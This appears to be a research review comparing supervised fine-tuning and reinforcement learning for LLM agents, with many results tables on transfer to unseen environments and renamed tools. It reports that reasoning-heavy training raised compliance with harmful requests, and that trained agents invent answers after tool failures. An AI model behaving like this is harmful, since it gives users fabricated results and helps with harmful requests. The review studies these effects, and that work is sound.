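| Training data | Mathematics | Programming | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| Checked solutions with long reasoning | 95.1 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 82.4 | 40.3 | 71.7 |
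| Human-written solutions of mixed quality | 74.8 | 20.4 | 52.8 |
| An arithmetic game, with long reasoning | 91.5 | 43.8 | 61.3 |

The human-written solutions answered the same questions but were short and sometimes skipped steps. Training on them lowered all three scores, including mathematics. The imitation loss was the same in every row, so it cannot explain why the scores differ.

The arithmetic game is Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. It involves almost no mathematical knowledge, but the recorded solutions show how to try an approach, check it and go back when it fails. Training on these solutions raised the programming score by six points, which suggests that the model learned a way of working that it could use on other tasks. Ren and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, but InternLM2.5-20B gained less than one point in mathematics from the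 same data.

The benefit depended heavily on the starting model. The team trained four sizes of Qwen3 on the checked solutions with long reasoning:

| Parameters | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 58.9 → 56.2 | 9.1 → 7.0 | 14.3 → 9.4 | 35.0 → 33.7 |
| 4 billion | 70.8 → 86.2 | 20.6 → 24.4 | 14.6 → 37.9 | 49.2 → 47.7 |
| 8 billion | 76.8 → 90.1 | 29.1 → 31.0 | 37.5 → 48.5 | 54.8 → 56.6 |
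| 14 billion | 77.8 → 95.1 | 37.5 → 55.1 | 41.8 → 63.3 | 64.2 → 68.9 |

The smallest model seems to have copied the style of the reasoning without its function. On one problem it found the right candidates early, then wrote that it should check them dozens of times until it ran out of tokens. The largest model checked each candidate and stopped. When the team compared how well the two models predicted the training text, the largest model's advantage was concentrated in words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which often mark a conclusion or a change of approach. (The paper says the smallest model gained little or nothing on every benchmark, but its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, rose from 22.0% to 33.7%.)

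Many of the agents in the earlier experiments had 7 or 8 billion parameters and came from older model families, so weak starting models may explain some of their failures. But greater size alone did not prevent such failures, since the 70-billion-parameter Agent-FLAN still made only about half as much progress in new environments as the Instruct model.

Training on good demonstrations can also outperform training with reward in some conditions. Ren and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the same problems, for the same number of updates. The better of two GRPO versions scored 86.6% in mathematics and 44.0% in programming, well below SFT. But the SFT model learned from a larger model's reasoning, and the team did not match the total computing power used by the two methods.

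Training on solutions with long reasoning also made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. On a set of such requests, the share it fully complied with rose from 20.0% to 53.7%, but only to 23.3% when the training solutions had no long reasoning.

### Conversations and more environments

One of the earliest remedies, used in AgentTuning (2023) and Agent-FLAN (2024), was to mix ordinary conversations into the training data to keep the model's general abilities while it learned to act. In *AgentBank*, Song, Xiong and colleagues (2024) later compared both agents with their own model, Samoyed. They trained it on 51,287 trajectories, about 27 times as many as AgentTuning used. These came from 16 tasks and were mixed with general instructions and code.

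Larger collections can still leave out the hardest tasks. According to Song and colleagues, AgentTuning's filter discarded more than 90% of the generated trajectories because GPT-4 had failed, which left mostly easier tasks. When they built AgentBank, they instead gave GPT-4 its failed attempt and the right answer for some tasks, asked it to try again, and ran the new actions to check that they worked. For other tasks, they searched for a solution with access to the environment's code, or converted an official solution into actions.

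The table shows scores on five held-out tasks for models with 7 billion parameters. Vicuna was trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT, and CodeLlama was trained mainly on program code. Neither was tuned on these collections of trajectories.

| Model | Search questions | Mathematics | Bash commands | Web pages | SciWorld | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 4.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
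| Vicuna | 8.8 | 14.0 | 19.0 | 18.2 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| CodeLlama | 1.0 | 13.0 | 21.8 | 41.3 | 5.5 | 16.5 |
| AgentLM (AgentTuning) | 19.2 | 13.0 | 50.5 | 13.5 | 13.3 | 21.9 |
| Agent-FLAN | 22.2 | 11.0 | 53.1 | 17.9 | 14.1 | 23.7 |
| Samoyed (AgentBank) | 32.0 | 18.0 | 59.2 | 24.2 | 14.2 | 29.5 |

AgentLM's lead over Vicuna comes almost entirely from search questions and Bash, the command language of many operating systems. AgentTuning's data included operating-system tasks, so AgentLM had probably already trained on Bash. At 13 billion parameters, Vicuna had a higher average than AgentLM (25.6 against 23.3). Conversation data alone may therefore account for a good part of what these agents gained on held-out tasks. Fu and colleagues also found that conversations improved Agent-FLAN and AgentRefine, which supports this explanation.

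Samoyed has the best average, but some of the held-out tasks resemble its training data, which included other search questions, other mathematics problems, and the SQL part of the benchmark that supplied the Bash test. SciWorld is probably the least familiar of the five, since its commands and science experiments have no close match in the training data. Samoyed scored 14.2 on it, almost the same as Agent-FLAN and only slightly above Vicuna. The 13-billion-parameter version did somewhat better, with 18.4 against AgentLM's 14.6. Training on more environments therefore helped most on tasks that resembled the training tasks.

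These agents all started from Llama 2, so the comparison cannot show whether a broad collection would keep a stronger model from losing abilities it already has.

The five tasks used their ordinary commands. In Gu and colleagues' WebShop test, neither AgentLM nor Agent-FLAN followed new commands, although both had been trained partly on conversations.

*Agent Data Protocol* (Song, Ramaneti and colleagues, 2025) converted 13 existing datasets to one format and combined them into a still larger collection of 1.3 million trajectories. Models trained on this collection improved by an average of about 20% over their base models, and training on the mixture worked better than training on individual datasets.

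That average doesn't measure performance in new environments, because some of the test environments were also in the training data. The tests were SWE-bench Verified, WebArena, AgentBench and GAIA (a set of research questions). The training data included thousands of software-repair trajectories, 4,200 trajectories from WebArena itself, and the AgentTuning trajectories, which cover several of AgentBench's environments.

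The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. About 83% of the trajectories come from one synthetic dataset, where they average 1.3 turns, and another 8% come from a dataset of single-turn examples. Across the whole collection, trajectories average about 1.8 turns, although developers can train on a more balanced mixture.

The conversion could even make the frozen-prompt problem worse. Before training, a script translates every dataset's actions into those of the agent program that will use the model, so the model practises many more tasks but with a single set of commands. This is convenient if the program never changes its commands, but under the frozen-prompt hypothesis it also removes a reason for the model to read them. A test with renamed actions would show whether that happens.

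### Past trajectories in the prompt

Ferraz and colleagues tried another way to make a model use its prompt. For each task, a search program finds the two most similar trajectories in a stored collection and adds them to the prompt. The model sees such examples during both fine-tuning and testing, so it can learn to use them.

The team divided the tasks by type. In ALFWorld, the training tasks were placing an object, cleaning and placing one, and examining one under a lamp. The new types were heating an object, cooling one, and placing two. These are the success rates after fine-tuning, in percent:

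| Model | Familiar types, no examples | New types, no examples | New types, examples in test only | New types, examples in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 98.6 | 34.4 | 67.2 | 88.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.6 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.3 | 21.3 | 70.5 | 90.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, long-context version | 98.6 | 23.0 | 68.9 | 91.8 |

The second column shows that a model can score well on the usual test and still fail at new types of task. Qwen2.5 7B completed 94.1% of tasks in rooms it had never seen when it was trained on all six types. When it was trained on only three, it completed 21.3% of tasks of the other types, even though the house worked the same way and accepted the same commands.

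In ALFWorld, training with examples improved every model's performance on the new types. In SciWorld, it raised Ministral's success rate from 15.6% to 42.2% and Qwen2.5 7B's from 7.8% to 29.7%, but did not help Gemma.

However, the stored collection contained expert attempts at the new types of task. The model had not trained on heating an object, but its prompt could show an expert heating one. Ferraz and colleagues tested how much this mattered by changing what was in the collection. For Ministral, the average success rates on new types over three runs were:

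| Stored trajectories | ALFWorld, ordinary training | ALFWorld, trained with examples | SciWorld, ordinary training | SciWorld, trained with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All for the new types | 68.3 | 91.8 | 31.2 | 47.9 |
| Five for each new type | 50.8 | 83.6 | 22.9 | 54.7 |
| Familiar types only | 29.5 | 41.5 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| None | 31.1 | 30.6 | 14.6 | 3.1 |

Five examples of each new type of task were enough for most of the gain. With no examples, the specially trained agent was no better than the ordinary one in ALFWorld and much worse in SciWorld. It had learned to use relevant examples but had not become better at working out an unfamiliar task without them.

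Training with examples still helped, though less, when the collection contained only familiar types of task. Qwen2.5 7B then completed 50.8% of the new ALFWorld tasks, compared with 24.6% after ordinary training. The agent may have combined steps from different examples, since heating an object also involves finding it, carrying it and putting it down.

Failed attempts could also help. Without fine-tuning, Ministral failed all 61 new ALFWorld tasks. With those failures stored, the agent trained with examples completed 60.7% of the tasks, about twice its rate with nothing stored. It may have learned from the mistakes, but the failed attempts could also have shown it where the objects were. The same procedure gave only 4.7% in SciWorld.

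All of these tests used the training environments and the original commands. The retrieved examples also used those commands, so the model could still copy the wording from an example without using the list of commands. A useful next test would rename the commands in the list but leave the old names in the examples.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The existing studies change several things at once. AgentBank changed the tasks, how solutions were written and the amount of data, while AgentRefine changed the environments and the mistakes. A better experiment would start every run from the same instruction-tuned model and give each the same total computation, including what the expert uses to produce data.

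It could train on ALFWorld, WebShop and BabyAI, and keep SciWorld, PDDL and Jericho for testing. The runs would be:

| Run | Training | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Expert trajectories without mistakes, with fixed command names | None |
| New wording | The same trajectories, with the commands renamed each time | Unchanging instructions |
| Corrections | Another model's mistakes, followed by expert corrections | No mistakes in the data |
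| Own situations | Expert corrections to the student's own mistakes | Training only on situations the expert reached |
| Reward | The student's own attempts, trained by reward | The imitation objective |

The first two changes can each be compared with the baseline. The effect of the student's own attempts is harder to isolate, because those attempts also include mistakes. The fourth run should therefore be compared with the third, with the same number of mistakes in both. The fifth should start from the same situations as the fourth but replace the expert's actions with a reward.

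RL also trains the model on its own wording, which Shenfeld and colleagues found to be important. An extra run in which the model imitates only its own successful attempts would help separate the effect of training on its own wording from the effect of learning from failures.

The researchers would test every model, including the one without agent-tuning, in the same familiar and new environments, using both original and renamed commands in each. They could measure recovery directly by inserting the same failed command into each agent's history and counting how often the agent repeats it.

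If unchanging instructions are the main cause, the second run should remove most of the performance loss from renaming. If missing corrections are the main cause, the third run should reduce repetition after the inserted failure. The causes may also combine, so another supervised run should include all three changes to the data. If that run matches or beats both the untuned model and the reward run in new environments, better demonstrations are enough for a model of that kind. If it falls well short of the reward run, the objective probably matters too.

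The test also needs enough tasks. For two success rates near 50%, each measured on $n$ separate tasks, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{0.5/n}$. That is 6 percentage points with ALFWorld's 134 tasks and 16 with Jericho's 20. A 10-point difference would need about 200 tasks per agent to reach two standard errors, although giving every agent the same tasks usually reduces that number.

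Given Ren and colleagues' results, the researchers should test several checkpoints, since the ranking of the runs could change during training, and choose the final one using tasks that are not in the test. They should also repeat the experiment with a larger model, because a smaller model may learn only to imitate the wording of checks from data that teach a 14-billion-parameter model to check its work.

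## Whether training by reward carries over to unseen environments

If the imitation objective causes the failures, agents trained by reward should improve in environments they have never seen, or at least not get worse. Two studies from 2026 tested this by training agents with RL in one environment at a time and trying them in others. Scores in the new environments rose by about three points on average in one study and nearly always fell in the other.

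### One training environment, four new ones

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, without agent-tuning them first. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, BabyAI, TextCraft and SearchQA, where the agent answers questions using a search engine. The tasks came from the AgentGym project, which Xi also led. The scores below are for the 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over eight attempts per task. An asterisk marks the training environment.

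| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Gain where trained | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | | |
| WebShop | 86.5* | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1* | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9* | 31.5 | 78.0 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0* | 72.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
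| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8* | +21.8 | −3.2 |

The average gain was 41.5 points in the training environment and 3.4 points elsewhere. The smaller model gained 3.3 points elsewhere.

Even that small gain depends heavily on BabyAI, the only one of the five environments that lists the valid actions at every step. Without BabyAI as a test environment, the 7-billion-parameter model's average gain falls to 1.7 points. Scores in ALFWorld and SearchQA fell slightly on average. Xi and colleagues think these two are hard to transfer to because they reject inexact actions and give little feedback.

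The largest gain was in WebShop after training on SearchQA. In one example, the untrained agent pastes the whole shopping request into the search box, while the trained one searches for the key details. That looks like a skill that carried over, but both environments call the action "search", so familiar wording may also have helped.

The largest loss was also in WebShop, where training on BabyAI cut the score from 28.6 to 10.3. The paper's explanation is that the agent came to depend on BabyAI's list of valid actions, which other environments do not provide. But the same training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4. Dependence on the list should have hurt both models, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

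RL did not prevent loops either. In SearchQA, an agent trained on ALFWorld kept sending nearly identical searches and getting the same results until it failed.

Xi and colleagues did not train any agents by imitation on the same tasks, so their study can't show whether RL transfers better than SFT. In the nearest comparison, Xia and colleagues' Llama model lost 8.4 points in WebShop after SFT on ALFWorld, whereas this Qwen model gained 5.7 after RL on ALFWorld. The difference fits the fourth explanation, but the two studies used different models and test procedures.

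### Harder tasks in the same environment

RL transferred much better when only the difficulty changed. Xi and colleagues divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones, according to how well the untrained 7-billion-parameter model did on them. These are its scores on the hard tasks:

| Environment | No training | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
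| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

Training on easy tasks alone produced 64% to 94% of the improvement that training on hard tasks did. Easy and hard tasks share the same environment, so much of what the agent learned must have been about the environment itself, such as its commands and how it responds.

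### Training in several environments

Xi and colleagues also trained the larger model in two environments in turn, for all 20 ordered pairs. Its score in the first environment fell by an average of only two points during the second stage, although its TextCraft score dropped from 80.9 to 71.6 after training on SearchQA. Scores in the second environment were on average 2.3 points lower than those from training there alone, and were higher in only 5 of the 20 pairs, although the paper reports that they match or exceed them.

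Training in two environments instead of one barely improved performance in unseen environments. Training in a pair raised scores over the untrained model by an average of 3.8 points in the three environments outside that pair, compared with 3.4 points after training in one.

The order of the training environments could matter. The model scored 76.3 on BabyAI after training on WebShop and then ALFWorld, but 49.7 when the order was reversed, below its score of 67.0 before training. Training on either environment alone had raised the BabyAI score.

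Training on all five environments in sequence worked about as well as mixing their tasks together. Both methods gave good results across the five, but neither left an unseen environment to test on.

### Losses in a Llama model

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan et al., 2026) reports a similar experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that found losses instead of small gains. The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so the researchers first trained it to give it some ability there. One starting version had 20 steps of RL in WebShop. The other also had SFT on expert trajectories from SciWorld and on the model's own attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop.

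These are the success rates for the version with SFT, averaged over three training runs:

| RL training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5* | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0* | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8* | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2* |

All 12 scores outside the training environment fell, as did four of the six for the version without SFT. The model had only just learned some of these abilities, which may have made them easier to lose than Qwen's, but neither study tested this.

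With the initial SFT, RL in one environment lowered scores less in other environments that the SFT data covered, but more in Sokoban, which it did not cover. After RL in Sokoban, the WebShop score fell from 34.4 to 15.0 without SFT, but only from 38.3 to 34.0 with it. After RL in WebShop, the Sokoban score rose slightly without SFT (12.5 to 12.8) and fell with it (14.1 to 9.0).

Reasoning before each action during RL also protected other abilities. When Liu and colleagues trained the version with SFT in ALFWorld, it scored 30.5 on WebShop if reasoning was on during RL and 1.0 if it was off. In ALFWorld, the version without SFT did slightly better without reasoning (77.0 against 73.0), so testing only there would not have revealed the damage.

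The team then added irrelevant text to the observations during training, so that the agent had to pick out what mattered. Success in new environments rose by between 6% and 33% relative to RL without the added text. The paper reports larger gains for the version without SFT, but they do not match the scores it reports. Even with the added text, 14 of the 15 scores were still lower than before RL.

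### Better feedback during training

Another possibility is that ordinary RL gives the agent too little information to learn from. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Just Fine-tune the Agent, Tune the Environment*, changed the feedback and used no expert trajectories. They trained on 400 problems from version 3 of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), where an agent handles a series of user requests with tools for jobs such as managing files or booking travel. Training had four stages:

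1. The agent earns reward for writing valid tool calls, whether or not they complete the task.
2. It works on basic tasks, with a reward for partial progress and error messages that explain what went wrong.
3. It also gets harder tasks, in which information or a tool is missing or the context is very long.
4. The ordinary error messages return, as in the test.

In the second stage, for example, a failed flight search returns "Invalid airport code" instead of "No available route", which suggests that the agent should look up the code first. The progress reward for a task with $T$ requests is

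$$R_P=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^{\text{state}}\,r_t^{\text{exec}},$$

where $r_t^{\text{state}}$ is 1 if request $t$ leaves the environment in the correct state, and $r_t^{\text{exec}}$ is 1 if the tools return the correct results. Getting three of four requests right earns 0.75, while a pass-or-fail reward would give nothing. With a pass-or-fail reward, the agent learned almost nothing on tasks with missing information or tools.

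Environment Tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 7.0% to 36.9% on other BFCL problems, while plain GRPO raised it to 17.4%. The advantage over plain GRPO may be smaller, because *SEAL* (2026) reran both methods on the same model and got 37.0% for Environment Tuning and 30.8% for plain GRPO, with one training run each.

Lu and colleagues tested performance outside the training distribution on web search and memory tasks from a later version of BFCL and on the agent tasks in another benchmark, ACEBench. The table shows average scores in percent.

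| Model | BFCL version 3 | Web search | Memory | ACEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 5.5 | 1.0 | 15.9 | 1.7 |
| The same, with Environment Tuning | 28.3 | 15.0 | 18.1 | 4.2 |
| xLAM-2 (SFT) | 70.5 | 5.0 | 13.3 | 1.7 |
| BitAgent (SFT) | 37.0 | 4.5 | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| ToolACE-2 (SFT) | 38.0 | 9.0 | 22.8 | 8.3 |
| ToolACE-2, with Environment Tuning | 47.2 | 14.0 | 19.6 | 15.0 |
| watt-tool (SFT) | 35.7 | 4.0 | 13.3 | 2.5 |
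| watt-tool, with Environment Tuning | 54.3 | 8.0 | 19.4 | 7.5 |

Environment Tuning improved eight of the nine scores in the new tests, including web search, which rose from 1.0% to 15.0%. These results are better evidence of transfer than the average results from training in a single environment, although the new tests still consist of calling tools.

The evidence against SFT is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper describes xLAM-2's fall from 70.5% to 5.0% as a collapse, but those scores come from different benchmarks, and Llama without the extra training scored only 1.0% on web search. All four SFT models beat it there. The memory tasks were the only ones where most of them did worse than Llama. ToolACE-2, trained only with SFT, also beat Llama trained with Environment Tuning on both the memory tasks and ACEBench.

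These models were released separately and trained on different data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the training objective. Environment Tuning replaces imitation with reward, but it also changes the feedback and the order of tasks. The ACEBench scores are probably based on about 50 tasks, since scores on its two parts move in steps of 5 and 3.3 points.

### Renamed tools and reworded requests

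Gu and colleagues' renaming tests did not isolate the effect of RL. Lv and colleagues provide a closer comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same Beijing tools either by SFT or by RL, with similar amounts of computing power. The RL reward depended on the final answer and the output format. These are the accuracies at the end of training, in percent:

| Test | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
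| Original tools and requests | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Distance tool renamed | 81.6 | 91.4 |
| Coordinate tool renamed | 75.5 | 91.7 |
| Adult ticket-price tool renamed | 78.5 | 87.7 |
| User's request reworded | 78.3 | 74.8 |
| Irrelevant details added to the request | 75.2 | 61.0 |

The RL agent handled new tool names better, even though its list of tools was just as fixed during training. Both agents got worse when the names were random strings, but the RL agent kept more of its accuracy. This supports the fourth explanation, because the frozen-prompt hypothesis alone does not predict a difference between the two methods.

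RL made this agent less sensitive to changed tool names but more sensitive to changes in the user's request. Adding irrelevant details to the request lowered the RL agent's accuracy by a third and the SFT agent's by less than a tenth. RL's advantage on tool names may not extend to other agents, since Tajdini and colleagues' RL agent did not become more robust to altered tools.

Lv and colleagues also tested both agents on a medical registration task, where the tools were new but depended on one another in the same way as the old ones. The SFT agent did poorly, while the RL agent did better. When they instead reversed the required order of tool use, both agents did badly, often following the old order even though the prompt described the new one.

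RL left another weakness that demonstrations could fix. When an essential tool failed and no other tool could replace it, the SFT agent tended to ignore the error and give an unsupported answer. The RL agent usually noticed the failure but still made up an answer, probably because every training problem had an answer. Adding examples of refusal and other disturbances to the SFT data raised the SFT agent's refusal rate in this test from 0.2% to 99.6%.

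Varying the environment also helps in RL. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) reports that RL on altered tool-use data made a 3-billion-parameter model more robust. The model also recovered about 27% of the performance it had been losing when tools failed while running, although its training included no such failures.

### Combining demonstrations with reward

Developers now often use both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). Lv and colleagues cite the large Chinese models DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 as their reason for studying the two together. Experiments that use only one method, in one or two environments, leave out a broad set of demonstrations before RL and many environments during it, both of which could improve transfer.

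*EnvFactory* (2026) comes closer to this practice on a small scale. It trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters by SFT and then RL, using 50, 75 or 85 generated environments. Scores on BFCL's multi-turn tasks rose with the number of environments for all three model sizes. This is more encouraging than Xi and colleagues' result with two environments, but the smaller sets of environments probably also contained fewer tasks, so the variety of environments may not explain the whole gain.

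A good BFCL score is also weak evidence of ability on other kinds of task. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) compares the 8-billion-parameter EnvFactory model with its own model of the same size. The EnvFactory model scored 77.6 overall on BFCL, against 78.6 for the Trajectory2Gym model, and the two tied on basic multi-turn tasks. But the EnvFactory model was 47.5 points behind on Tau2, a customer-service benchmark where each action has to fit what the agent has already learned and done. Trajectory2Gym's models with 4 billion or more parameters also beat the reported score of GPT-5.5 on BFCL's basic multi-turn tasks. That result probably reflects training suited to the benchmark more than greater general ability.

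The small-model experiments are therefore a better guide to what can go wrong than to how much ability a leading model would lose. Liu and colleagues' results are the most relevant to training that combines SFT and RL, because their SFT protected abilities in the environments it covered but not in Sokoban. A larger model trained in thousands of environments may have far fewer such gaps. To measure them, researchers would need to test the model before and after each training stage in environments that neither the demonstrations nor the RL covered.
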